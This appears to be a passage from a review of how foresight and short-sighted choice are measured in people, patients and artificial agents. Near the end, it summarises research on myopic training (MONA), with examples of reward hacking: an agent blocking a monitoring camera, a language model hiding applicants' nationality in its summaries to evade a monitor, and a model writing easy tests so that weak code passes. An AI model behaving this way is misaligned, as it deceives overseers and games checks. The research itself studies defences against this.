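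With six choices left, the choices of 28 of the 30 players also became more variable, meaning that they depended less on which machine had paid more so far. The best strategy is not random, but *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* points out that the best choices can't feasibly be calculated in most problems of this kind, and that well-judged randomness can earn almost as much. Psychologists call the first effect directed exploration and the second random exploration.

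*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* replicated both effects. In a related task, *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* found that when people had more choices left, they more often chose options with lower average rewards and options they knew less about.

The two effects seem to have partly separate causes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, inhibiting an area at the front of the brain with magnetic stimulation affected information seeking but not variability. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports less random exploration in older adults. An experimenter who measured only one of the effects might therefore miss some people's response to the future.

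### Exploration and impatience

If people explore for the sake of later rewards, those who discount later rewards more should explore less. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 82 students, who played the Horizon Task and answered 27 questions such as whether they would prefer $11 today or $30 in a week.

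The horizon had modest average effects. Students chose the less familiar machine in 51 per cent of one-choice games and 55 per cent of six-choice games, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of choices going to the machine with the lower average showed a statistically significant rise, from 29 to 36 per cent.

Students who discounted money more steeply showed a smaller rise in information seeking between games with one choice left and games with six, with a correlation of −0.30. The theory predicts this smaller rise, but not the results within each kind of game. Steep discounters chose the unfamiliar machine more often with one choice left, when discounting should make no difference, and there was no correlation with six choices left, when it should matter. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people may also like risk, which would attract them to the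 unfamiliar machine in both kinds of game. Their lack of concern for the future would then offset this attraction in the longer games. The study did not measure risk taking, so this explanation is untested.

The discounting that the questionnaire measures could hardly affect choices in the task. Under the questionnaire's model, an amount A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD), and the most impatient student had a k of about 0.25. For that student, a one-minute delay would reduce a reward's value by less than 0.02 per cent. If the questionnaire and the task are related, a shared trait such as impulsiveness is a more likely reason than a common discount factor.

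### Planning or a rule of thumb

A player can react to the number of choices left without planning how to use them. She may have learned, in the laboratory or long before, that trying unfamiliar things early is usually worthwhile. The rule "try the unfamiliar machine when the game is long" would produce the same rise in information seeking as planning.

One way to test for such a rule is to create a situation where following it leads to poor choices. In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2024), 163 adults picked apples from pairs of trees, with one or four free choices per game. In half the blocks, players saw only the apple they picked, and in the other half they also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree. When players saw both apples, they got the same information whichever tree they chose,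 so a planner had no reason to pick the less familiar tree more often in longer games.

Players still did so, and the effect of game length was not significantly smaller than in the ordinary blocks, although they chose the less familiar tree less often overall. We would expect this if they relied partly on a rule of thumb. Nussenbaum and Daw mention this explanation, and also that people may take more risks when they have more chances to recover.

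They prefer a third explanation, that people learn less from apples they only see than from apples they pick. On average, an unpicked apple influenced later choices about 77 per cent as much as a picked one. Someone who learns this way, and takes it into account, still has a reason to pick from the tree she wants to learn about. Players who learned more from unpicked apples also reduced their information seeking more when the game showed both apples. This fits the explanation, but attentive players might both learn more from what they see and notice when exploration is pointless. The experiment can't rule out that many players simply used the length of the game as a cue.

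The rise in variability is weaker evidence of planning. In *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024) used a computer to search for short programs that earn high rewards in the Horizon Task. One successful program adds up the rewards from each machine and tends to choose the machine with the higher total, with a fixed amount of randomness. If two machines have each paid twice, averaging 60 and 50, their totals are 120 and 100. After the better machine pays another 60, the gap grows from 20 to 80, so the next choice varies less even though the amount of randomness is the same.

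Because choices become more consistent as the totals grow, a program for a long game can start with more randomness. Correa and colleagues searched for the best setting separately for each game length, penalizing complicated programs. The first free choice was more random in the long game, as it is in people. The program does not predict later rewards, and its setting reflects them only because the search selected programs by their earnings over the whole game. A person could acquire a similar habit through experience.

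A player who uses such a rule still doesn't behave like Ana, since her choices depend on the future. She would differ from a planner when the future changes in a way that the rule doesn't cover. For example, an experimenter could use only six-choice games and announce in some of them that new machines will replace the present pair after the first free choice. What a player learns from that choice would then be useless. A planner should stop seeking information on hearing this, while a player who goes by the length of the game should carry on.

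### Choices that determine the next options

Players can also show foresight by giving up a known amount to improve their next options. In *Cognitive mechanisms of learning in sequential decision-making under uncertainty* (2024), 28 people chose between two partly filled containers of water, where more water meant a higher reward. Some choices stood alone, and others came in groups of two or three. Within a group, taking the larger container lowered the average amount in the next pair by G, and taking the smaller one raised it by G.

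If the two containers differ by d, taking the smaller one first gives the player d less now but makes both containers in the next pair 2G larger than if the player had taken the larger one. In a group of two, a player with discount factor γ should therefore take the smaller one first if γ is above d/(2G). A next-step player should take the larger one whether or not another choice follows.

When choices stood alone, 26 of the 28 people learned to take the larger container consistently. When choices came in groups, 22 learned to take the smaller one until the last choice and then the larger one. The same kind of switch occurs at the end of a Harvard game, but here it happens every two or three choices. People who had worked out the strategy for groups of one size applied it to the other size, so they had learned more than a fixed sequence. They might have understood how their choices changed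 the next pair, or they might just have adopted the rule "small until last".

Most of the six who did not learn the strategy kept taking the larger container. Impatience is an unlikely reason. The differences between containers ranged from 1 to 20 per cent of a container's height, and G was large enough that taking the larger one first never gave the higher total, so G must have exceeded 10 per cent. When the difference was only 1 per cent, a player who understood the task should have taken the smaller one first with any discount factor above 0.05. Ignorance is the more natural explanation, because the experimenters had not told people how their choices would affect the next pair and gave no score at the end of a group.

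The experimenters also asked people to find the strategy with the highest total, and paid them the same amount whatever they chose. The result therefore shows that most people can learn to give up an immediate reward when asked to look for the best total. It is weaker evidence of how often they would do so without being asked.

### Sorting people into planning types

In the University of York discussion paper *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) studied whether and how people plan. In an experiment in Rome, 71 people each worked through 27 problems. In each problem, the player divided €40 between Left and Right. A random draw then selected one side, and the player divided the money on that side between a new Left and Right. A second draw determined the payoff. Players could see the chances for both draws from the start, and at the end each received the payoff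 from one randomly selected problem.

Their myopic type makes the first division as if the first draw settled the payment. The other three types consider both draws but differ in how they handle a possible change of mind. People may overweight small chances and underweight large ones, so the division that seemed best in advance may no longer seem best after the first draw. A naive player doesn't expect this and changes the plan. A resolute player sticks to the original plan. A sophisticated player expects to reconsider and allows for it from the start.

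The experiment varies the chances in the second draw. In one worked example, Left has a 60 per cent chance in the first draw. If the chance of a second Left after a first Left rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the myopic player still puts €20 on Left at the start. The naive and resolute players each raise their initial bet on Left from €25.55 to €28.88, and the sophisticated player raises it from €20 to €24.69.

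Hey and Panaccione fitted all four types to each person's decisions. The table shows how many people each type fitted best, and how many it fitted significantly better, at the 5 per cent level, than the other types.

| Type | Best fit | Significantly better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 39 | 22 |
| Sophisticated | 16 | 6 |
| Naive | 9 | 2 |
| Myopic | 7 | 6 |
| None | – | 35 |

On the best fits, only about one person in ten was myopic, which may be slightly too low. When Hey and Panaccione simulated 100 myopic players, the method misclassified 30 of them, mostly as naive or resolute, but it never classified a simulated player of another type as myopic. If the same error rates applied to the real players, about ten of them were myopic, rather than the seven classified that way.

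The larger uncertainty concerns the 35 people who fitted no type significantly better than the others. Some of them may have divided the money in proportion to the chances, for example €24 on Left and €16 on Right when the chances were 60 and 40 per cent. Someone could do this out of habit, without thinking about the second draw, but it is also the best plan for a person who weighs chances accurately and values money logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same to her. With those preferences, all four types make identical decisions, so the experiment can't show whether she looked ahead.

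Everyone received their money at the end, so a myopic first division can't be due to impatience. More likely, the person didn't consider the second draw or didn't understand how it affected the payment. Hey and Panaccione were surprised to find so many resolute players. They thought showing all the chances on the opening screen might have encouraged people to think about the final outcomes, though the software otherwise presented the problem one step at a time.

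### What people look up before choosing

Experimenters can also record whether people look at later payoffs. In one method, the payoffs are hidden behind boxes on a screen, and each box opens only while the cursor is over it. *A novel approach to studying strategic decisions with eye-tracking and machine learning* (Krol and Krol, 2017) describes a 2002 experiment in which Johnson and colleagues used this method with a bargaining game of several rounds. In theory, players should use backward induction, working out what would happen in the last round and reasoning back to the first. Johnson and colleagues concluded that people didn't do this because they didn't look far enough ahead.

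This evidence is most useful where choices are ambiguous. If a player doesn't react to a change in a later payoff, we can't tell from her choices whether she ignored it or considered it unimportant. If she never opened the box containing that payoff, and had no other way of knowing it, she can't have taken the change into account. Opening the box proves much less, since she may have been curious or looked at the number without using it.

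The method can also make people seem more short-sighted than they are. Krol and Krol point out that players may be reluctant to explore the screen when it takes effort. Someone who would have glanced at a later payoff on an open display may not bother to move the cursor to it. Eye tracking avoids this problem, but eye movements are hard to interpret. A player who looks back and forth between two options may be comparing them carefully or may just be undecided.

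Krol and Krol suggest learning from data what a given way of thinking looks like. Their 92 players chose numbers in simple games, first against a computer that was either predictable or random, and then against another person. A program learned to use response time, pupil size and the spread of a player's gaze to tell which kind of computer the player was facing, and it did so better than chance. Krol and Krol then used it to judge whether the games against people were more like those against the predictable computer or the random one.

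The same approach might work for foresight. An experimenter could ask players to maximise the next reward in some games and the total in others, train a program on their eye movements, and then apply it to games in which they choose freely. But people may look at the screen differently when told to plan than when they plan of their own accord.

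## Gambling tasks used with patients and drug users

Clinical researchers mostly study short-sighted choice by giving the same gambling task to patients or drug users and to people without the condition, then comparing their scores. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced the best-known of these tasks, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. They designed it for people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. One such patient, known as E.V.R., had perfect scores on a standard test of problem solving, but his decisions in daily life kept turning out badly.

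### The Iowa Gambling Task

The player receives a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks, A, B, C and D. Every card from A or B wins $100 and every card from C or D wins $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from A or B win $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, while ten from C or D win $500 and cost $250. Players know that they should make as much money as possible, but not what the penalties are or that the game ends after 100 cards.

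The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, often went back to A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept returning to A and B and took most of their cards from them. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain chose much like the healthy players. Healthy players improved with repetition, but E.V.R. never did, despite playing again after a month, once more the next day, and a fourth time six months later.

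Bechara and colleagues considered three explanations: the patients might find wins so attractive that later losses hardly count, be insensitive to losses, or be insensitive to later consequences of any kind. To test these, they reversed the decks so that the losses came immediately and the wins were delayed. In results that were then unpublished, the immediate losses influenced the patients more than the delayed wins did. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were unresponsive to the future in general, and called this "myopia". According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a 2025 review, healthy players learned to prefer the good decks in the reversed task too, while patients kept choosing the bad ones.

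### What the averages imply

A card from deck A or B loses $25 on average, and a card from C or D wins $25 on average. A player who knew these averages would choose C or D, whether to maximize winnings on the next card or over the next hundred. Any penalty is charged when the card is drawn, and the player's choices don't change what the decks contain. Apart from the order of the cards, the task is therefore a bandit problem, in which short-sighted and far-sighted strategies make the same choices.

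The patients' choices therefore can't show that they had a short horizon in the strict sense. They may have been slow to learn the decks' averages, given wins more weight than losses, or ignored rare losses. Results from the reversed task make a general attraction to wins a less likely explanation, but they are consistent with patients judging a deck by its usual payoff and neglecting rare outcomes.

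The fixed order of the cards complicates this slightly. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* (Chiu, Lin and colleagues, 2008) lists all 40 cards in each deck. Suppose Ana can see the top card of every deck and always takes the best one. She starts with two cards from A and eight from B, which win $100 each, but over the whole game she takes 80 of her 100 cards from C and D and earns $2,400. A planner who knew the full order would take 79 from C and D and earn $2,525. So looking ahead earns a little more for someone who knows the order, but even extreme short-sightedness doesn't lead to a preference for A and B.

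Real players don't know the order of the cards, and it mainly affects what they learn. The first eight cards of B win $100 each with no penalty, and the ninth brings a net loss of $1,150. No other deck starts as well, yet the usual score counts those first eight choices as mistakes. The next four cards win again and bring the deck's total back to plus $50, before the fourteenth brings another net loss of $1,150. To do well, a player has to give up a preference that the early results supported.

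In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the penalties on the bad decks began among the first cards. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players, which suggests that their difficulty lies at least partly in giving up an early preference.

Another possibility is that patients forget losses quickly. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of people with brain damage, concludes that patients seem to choose decks mostly by very recent outcomes. Bechara and colleagues noticed that after a large loss the patients avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players do, but soon went back to it. A player who judges deck B by the last four cards she took from it will see only wins more than half the time. She could care a great deal about the rest of the game and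 still choose B, because she considers too few of her past results.

The same review cites further evidence of myopia in these patients from studies of delay discounting, in which people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. These choices are better suited to testing for myopia, because the larger reward actually comes later.

### Frequent wins and the Soochow Gambling Task

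Healthy players' success in the Iowa task is not clear evidence of foresight either, because, as Chiu and colleagues point out, the good decks also lose less often. If a player draws ten cards from each deck, six cards from the two bad decks combined produce a net loss, compared with just over two from the two good decks. A player who avoids frequent losses will therefore tend to choose the good decks even without knowing which decks pay more in the long run.

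Chiu and colleagues designed the Soochow Gambling Task to separate the two influences. In this task, the bad decks usually win and the good decks usually lose. The table shows the result of each card after any penalty.

| Task and deck | Most common result | Losing cards out of 40 | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa A | +$100 | 20 | −$25 |
| Iowa B | +$100 | 4 | −$25 |
| Iowa C | +$50 | 5 | +$25 |
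| Iowa D | +$50 | 4 | +$25 |
| Soochow A | +$200 | 8 | −$50 |
| Soochow B | +$100 | 8 | −$50 |
| Soochow C | −$200 | 32 | +$50 |
| Soochow D | −$100 | 32 | +$50 |

Forty-eight students and other young adults each took 100 cards. They preferred the bad decks throughout, although less strongly as the game went on. After a card from A or B, they took the next one from A or B 65 per cent of the time. After a card from C or D, they were about equally likely to stay with those decks or leave them.

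Chiu and colleagues conclude that immediate gains guide healthy people too, and that healthy people are often short-sighted. The first conclusion describes the choices well, but short-sightedness in the strict sense can't explain them. The next card from C or D is worth $100 more on average than the next card from A or B, so a player who considered only the next card and knew the averages would choose C or D here as well.

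The order of the cards makes this hard to discover, because the rare result is the fifth card in every deck. A player who tries four cards from each deck has won $800 from A and $400 from B, and lost $800 on C and $400 on D, so the worse decks look better. One more card from each deck would correct this impression, but the player would have to return to C and D after losing on every card from them.

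After the game, 31 of the 48 players wrongly recalled A or B as the deck that had won them the most money overall. Because they had already seen these results, their mistake is a failure of learning or memory, and it is weak evidence of how much they cared about future cards.

The Iowa task gives similar evidence. Decks A and B have the same average, but B loses much less often. Chiu and colleagues found five studies that reported healthy players' choices for each deck separately, and players took B more often than A in all five. In four of them, they also took B more often than C or D. In a modified Iowa task by Crone and van der Molen, however, players responded to the frequency of losses but responded more to long-run value.

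### Drug users in a Harvard-type game

Games where choices change later payoffs are better for comparing how far ahead people look. Heyman and Dunn (2002), in *Decision biases and persistent illicit drug use*, tested 22 patients at drug clinics, who had used opiates or stimulants for ten years on average, and 21 people from the community who reported rarely using such drugs. Every choice earned the same amount of money but also affected the player's wait for the next trials. One option gave the shorter wait before the next trial, and the other gave the shorter average wait over the next two.

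The patients were more likely to choose the option that was better for one trial, while the comparison group favoured the one that was better over two. The experiment used five games, which differed in the size of the short-sighted option's immediate gain. Both groups made more far-sighted choices when this gain was smaller, and they differed most from each other when it was larger.

Everyone played the same games, so the difficulty of the games alone can't explain why the groups differed. Comparing the groups also links choices in the laboratory to behaviour outside it, which an experiment on students alone can't do. Unlike the Iowa task, this game separates the next-step strategy from a longer view, though the longer view covers only two trials.

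The reason for the patients' choices is still unclear. They might choose the shorter immediate wait out of impatience, or because they had not noticed the effect on the next wait. The difference between the groups was larger at larger gains, which fits both explanations, because a larger gain is more tempting to an impatient player and easier to notice for a player who sees nothing else.

According to the summary of one of Heyman's grants on Grantome, a research funding database, the clinic and comparison groups in this line of work also differed in education and IQ, but choices were more strongly related to drug history than to either. Education and IQ are therefore less likely to explain the choices, but working memory could still matter. *Disentangling the correlates of drug use in a clinic and community sample* (Heyman, Dunn and Mignone, 2014) later included working memory and impulsivity,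 along with IQ and education, in a statistical analysis of drug use.

Even a difference that remained after every such adjustment would not show whether short-sighted choice or drug use came first. People who choose short-sightedly may be more likely to become addicted, or years of drug use may impair learning. The drug's current effects could matter too. In an experiment with 51 smokers, Stillwell (2013), in *Intrapersonal externalities*, found that whether participants smoked or abstained in the morning best predicted their choices in a simplified Harvard game.

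### Impulsive people

In Otto, Markman and Love's 2012 study, *Taking More, Now*, more impulsive people took the tempting option more often in one game. They did better than less impulsive people in another environment, where the option that paid more immediately was also better in the long run.

Learning slowly or choosing more randomly should make people do worse in both environments, so neither seems to explain this result. The result also counts against the suggestion by Sims and colleagues that impulsive people do badly because they vary their choices more. Immediate rewards seem to have attracted the impulsive players more strongly. But this doesn't show that they gave later rewards less weight, because players who never looked for a later effect would show the same pattern of success and failure.

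The result also means that a tendency to take immediate rewards is not always a defect. In *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, Burk and Averbeck (2023) simulated players with different discount factors and pointed out that impulsive choices can be advantageous when future rewards are uncertain.

Stillwell found no link between impulsivity and choices in games of this general kind. He pooled seven of his experiments, with 351 people, and related the share of far-sighted choices to scores on the Barratt Impulsivity Scale, a standard questionnaire. The standardised effect was 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. With a sample of this size, the true effect is unlikely to be much larger than 0.1 in either direction. None of the questionnaire's subscales predicted choices either.

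The studies' results may differ because their games did. Stillwell's games, like those in Stillwell and Tunney's experiments, displayed the later cost separately from the immediate reward. If impulsive people do worse only when the later cost is hard to see, they probably differ in how they learn or what they look for, since valuing later rewards less should affect their choices in both kinds of game. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in other ways.

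In one of Stillwell's experiments, 45 students repeatedly set the speed of a factory machine. Running it fast produced more goods immediately but fewer over the whole game. Students advised to run it slowly produced more than those advised to run it fast. More and less impulsive students responded similarly to the advice.

### Working-memory load

Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind while using it. Bechara and colleagues suggested that their patients might be able to imagine future outcomes but not hold them in working memory long enough to act on them. Alternatively, they suggested that the imagined outcomes lack the bodily feelings that normally mark them as good or bad, an idea called the somatic marker hypothesis. Their early results favoured the second explanation, or a combination of the two.

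Bechara and colleagues also had some evidence that a simple memory problem didn't explain the patients' choices. E.V.R.'s working memory was normal on the tests he had taken, and several of the patients with damage elsewhere had memory defects but chose normally. But ordinary memory tests may not measure how well someone can track four decks at once. When healthy people with superior memory and IQ were asked to keep track of the penalties aloud, even they couldn't calculate what each deck had gained or lost.

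An experimenter can test the role of working memory in healthy people by giving them a second task to do while they choose. If the experimenter assigns the second task at random, the two groups should care equally about the future on average, so a difference in their choices must come from that task. Pang, Byrne and Worthy (2016), in *Working Memory Affects Attention to Loss Value and Loss Frequency in Decision-Making*, used this method with the Iowa and Soochow tasks and concluded that working memory affects how much attention people pay to the size and frequency of losses. Two groups that differ in working memory could therefore prefer different decks even if they cared equally about the future.

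Working-memory load also affects choice when there is no payoff schedule to learn. Hinson, Jameson and Whitney (2003), in *Impulsive Decision Making and Working Memory*, found that people discounted later amounts of money more under such a load. Adding a delay-discounting test to a gambling task therefore can't fully separate impatience from poor working memory, because poor working memory may affect performance on both tasks.

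Load may also just make people answer more randomly. Suppose someone would choose the later reward on 80 per cent of questions, but load makes her guess on a quarter of them. She will then choose it on only 72.5 per cent and seem more impatient, although she values later money as much as before. Checking whether her answers have become less consistent would help distinguish this from a real increase in discounting.

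### Whether a clinical test needs a single mechanism

Clinicians who use these tasks could fairly answer much of the criticism by pointing out that a test can be useful without isolating one cause. Bechara and colleagues presented their task first as a way to detect and measure an impairment that other laboratory tests missed, and only then as a way to investigate its causes. The task clearly separated their seven patients from the healthy players, and it would have done so whether the patients neglected the future, forgot past losses or stuck to an early preference.

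The task has since become standard in decision-making research, and *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* mentions that it is also sold for clinical assessment. But people do badly on it for many reasons. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists poor performance after damage to several other parts of the brain, including the amygdala and the striatum. A low score may therefore help detect a problem but do little to identify its cause.

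For individual diagnosis, the number of healthy people with low scores matters just as much. *Response to forgone payoffs* (2016) describes a 2002 study by Bechara and colleagues in which 61 per cent of people in treatment for alcohol or stimulant abuse scored in the range of the ventromedial patients, but so did 32.5 per cent of the comparison group. If a clinic tested 1,000 people, 100 of whom abused alcohol or stimulants, these rates would give about 61 low scores among the 100 and about 293 among the other 900. Only about one in six low scorers would have the problem, although the same rates are enough to show that the groups differ on average.

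The cause matters more when a clinician is choosing a treatment. A patient who keeps returning to deck B because she forgets its rare losses might be helped by a written record of what each deck has paid so far. The record would probably do little for a patient who already knows the totals and still prefers the bigger wins.

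## Tests of artificial agents

The programmer of an artificial agent often chooses its discount factor, and can therefore check whether a test of foresight gives the right answer. This check isn't possible with patients, because nobody can look up a patient's discount factor. Language models are more like people in this respect, since nobody has given them an explicit goal for gambling tasks and researchers have to infer their goals from their choices.

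### Agents with a known discount factor

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, built a task to separate short-sighted agents from far-sighted ones. At each step, the agent can either take 4 points and go back to the start, or move one place forward for no points. Six forward moves in a row earn 1,000 points. An agent that considers only the next step takes the 4 points every time. The agent in the experiment knew the rules, so ignorance of them could not explain its choices.

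With a discount factor of 0.4 or less, the agent always took the small reward and earned 792 points in 200 steps. With 0.6 or more, it always went for the large reward and earned 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered between the two.

The task separates the strategies well, but an observer cannot reliably infer the agent's discount factor from its choices. At a discount factor of 0.5, the 1,000 points are worth about 31 at the start of the six moves, while taking the small reward six times is worth about 8. A perfect planner should pursue the large reward at any discount factor above about 0.36. This agent did not do so at 0.4, and did so only some of the time at 0.5. It planned by sampling possible futures, and only one random sequence in 64 begins with six forward moves, so its samples probably often missed the large reward. Lamont and colleagues also attribute its inconsistent choices to inaccurate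 search. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude from the choices at 0.4 that the discount factor was below about 0.36, mistaking imperfect planning for impatience even though the agent knows all the rules.

A distant reward does not always require much planning. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proposed the effective horizon as a measure of how much lookahead a task requires. It is roughly the number of steps an agent must search to find the best next action, if it estimates the value of what follows by playing at random. One step is enough for many standard benchmark tasks, and common learning programs tend to succeed on those.

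In the six-move task, for example, suppose an agent moves forward once from the start and chooses at random after that. It can expect to earn about 16 points more in the long run from its new position than from the start, because it is closer to completing six forward moves. This is more than the 4 points it gave up, so the comparison favours moving forward, as it does at every later position. The agent can therefore find the best policy without working out the six-move route.

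Such an agent is still not following the next-step strategy, because the random play includes later rewards. Ana would ignore those later rewards and take the 4 points. Success on a task like this shows that later rewards influenced the agent, but not that it planned many steps ahead.

### Hidden incentives in short-sighted training

Programmers sometimes want an agent to ignore its effect on the future. A program that recommends news articles, for example, should learn what its readers like without making them easier to please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning programs meant to ignore such effects do so. Their basic test resembles a prisoner's dilemma between an agent's present and later selves. One action gives more reward now but makes the next situation worse, so an agent trained with a discount factor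 of 0 should always take it.

Some agents learned to take the other action. This could happen when an outer training process periodically compared several learners and copied the more successful ones. Each learner adjusted its choices only to immediate rewards, but the outer process selected learners by their results over a longer period. Q-learning also sometimes failed the test without an outer process. Both kinds of learner passed once the experimenters kept moving them between environments, so that a learner no longer faced the consequences of its own earlier choices.

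This test used small programs and is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed early on that the discount factor in an agent's code can differ from the horizon over which its training rewards success. Later work took up the related question of how to train an agent one step at a time and still get useful behaviour over many steps.

### Foresight from an overseer

The method that Farquhar and colleagues call MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", does this by adding an overseer's judgement to the reward. The agent learns to maximise, at each step,

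immediate reward + overseer's approval,

and ignores all rewards from later steps. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If the overseer's estimates were perfect, the agent would choose exactly as a planner does, for the same reason that a next-step player with suitable likings can copy one.

Training an agent one step at a time is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers do not want. An overseer may not recognise the early steps as part of a trick, but an agent trained this way has no incentive to take steps that earn a reward only later, unless the overseer approves of them.

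In the simplest of three experiments, an agent moves around a grid and is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in to earn two rewards. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while those that optimised one step at a time, with a good approval signal for each move, pushed in a single box as intended.

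The one-step agent would look far-sighted to someone watching, because it crosses the grid and pushes a box into place while earning no points from the game until the end. Without the approval, it would lose the same 0.01 points on every move except the last, so it would have no reason to approach a box. The discount factor was 0, and the foresight came from the overseer's approval. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate by adding noise, agents had to optimise over more steps to do the task well.

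The other two experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on two-step tasks. In one, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The experimenters had invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

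A summary that secretly conveys nationality receives no reward itself but makes the later decision easier, so a model should learn to write one only if training rewards the summary for that decision's success. Ordinary training did so, and the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, its decisions became much less accurate. The same change made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

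But the difference disappeared when the experimenters changed the source of the approval. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and rewarded each summary according to how that decision turned out. The model being trained still optimised each step alone, yet it again learned to convey nationality. An observer who found nationality hidden in the summaries therefore could not tell whether the training had covered one step or two without also knowing what the overseer approved of.

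In the third experiment, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning a reward for each of its own tests that the program passed. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Total reward is therefore a poor measure of useful foresight if an agent can influence how its work is judged.

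Farquhar and colleagues note that their method only removes an incentive. A model may have picked up a tendency to pursue long-term plans elsewhere in its training, and one-step optimisation may not remove it. So even complete knowledge of the last stage of training would not show how far ahead a model looks.

### Step-by-step choice in language models

Developers train language models to predict text, and then usually to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This training does not determine whether a model will consider later payoffs in a game described to it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that a model reasoning step by step in effect chooses whatever looks best at each step, and that this is why it fails at long tasks.

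Experimenters gave an agent questions to answer by following links through a network of facts. Each network contained a route to the answer, and the links were known in advance, so the agent did not have to discover the rules. The experimenters compared three ways of using the same model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The first method always followed the link that the model scored highest. The second, beam search, kept several promising routes open but still ranked them by these scores. The third looked ahead along possible routes before choosing a link.

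The strategies predict different choices where the network contains a "myopic trap", Wang and colleagues' term for a link that scores well but leads away from the answer. Both methods that relied on the scores often fell into such traps on the first move, and looking ahead made this much less common. All three methods did equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first move, and all three failed when the experimenters forced the agent into a trap.

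This is good evidence that early mistakes caused the failures and that looking ahead prevents many of them. It is weaker evidence that language models are short-sighted, because the experimenters imposed the rule of following the highest score. A model that chooses freely might consider where a link leads before judging it.

The same assumption limits the paper's mathematical results. Wang and colleagues prove that if an agent scores one action above another, there is a task in which the higher-scoring action earns nothing and the other leads to a reward as large as you like. Keeping more routes open does not help in the worst case, but looking one step ahead is enough in some tasks where every method based only on scores earns nothing. In the first proof, however, Wang and colleagues fix the scores and then choose a task where they fail. A model that knows the task can change its scores,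 and if each score equals the action's long-run value, choosing the highest score is optimal.

Wang and colleagues also built a system that looks ahead, passes the value of later outcomes back to earlier choices, and plans again after every move. Llama 3.1 8B often did better with this system than the larger GPT-4o did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. People improve similarly when a display shows them the later effects of their choices. Llama's improvement suggests that it had trouble working out the consequences of its choices, and is no evidence that it was indifferent to them.

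### Estimating patience from job offers

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure discount factors directly, using a standard problem from labour economics. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a job offer at some wage. She can accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse it and wait for the next day's offer.

A next-step worker accepts any wage above the benefit. A far-sighted worker holds out for more, and the lowest wage she accepts depends on her discount factor. Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and wages are spread evenly between $50 and $150. For a worker who wants as much money as possible, the lowest acceptable wage w solves

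w − 50 = [γ/(1 − γ)] × (150 − w)²/200.

The left-hand side is what she gives up today by refusing a wage of w. The right-hand side is the value of the chance that tomorrow's offer will be higher.

| Discount factor | Lowest acceptable daily wage |
|---|---|
| 0 | $50 |
| 0.5 | $77 |
| 0.9 | $113 |
| 0.99 | $137 |

Making many different offers can therefore narrow down the discount factor much more than playing one Harvard game. Cook and colleagues gave each model a series of offers and looked for the wage at which it switched from refusing to accepting. They stated the benefit, the distribution of wages and the daily chance of dying, so the models had nothing to learn by trial and error.

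They also told the models to maximise lifetime income, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the example, if the chance of dying is 1 per cent a day, this instruction implies a discount factor of 0.99, and the model should refuse anything below $137. Accepting $113 would fit a discount factor of 0.9, but the instruction gave the model no reason to be impatient. More likely, the model failed to calculate the value of waiting, or did not attempt to.

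The models also made choices that no discount factor can explain. Nearly all of them accepted some wages below the benefit, which leaves the worker worse off both immediately and in the long run. Larger models did this less often, but the two versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 with extra reasoning training did it more often than the ordinary version. Cook and colleagues conclude that the models' choices in the job search were less consistent, and their apparent preferences more fragile, than in a simple task of dividing money. Most of the models had between 7 and 27 billion parameters and dated from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

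### Fitting preferences and foresight together

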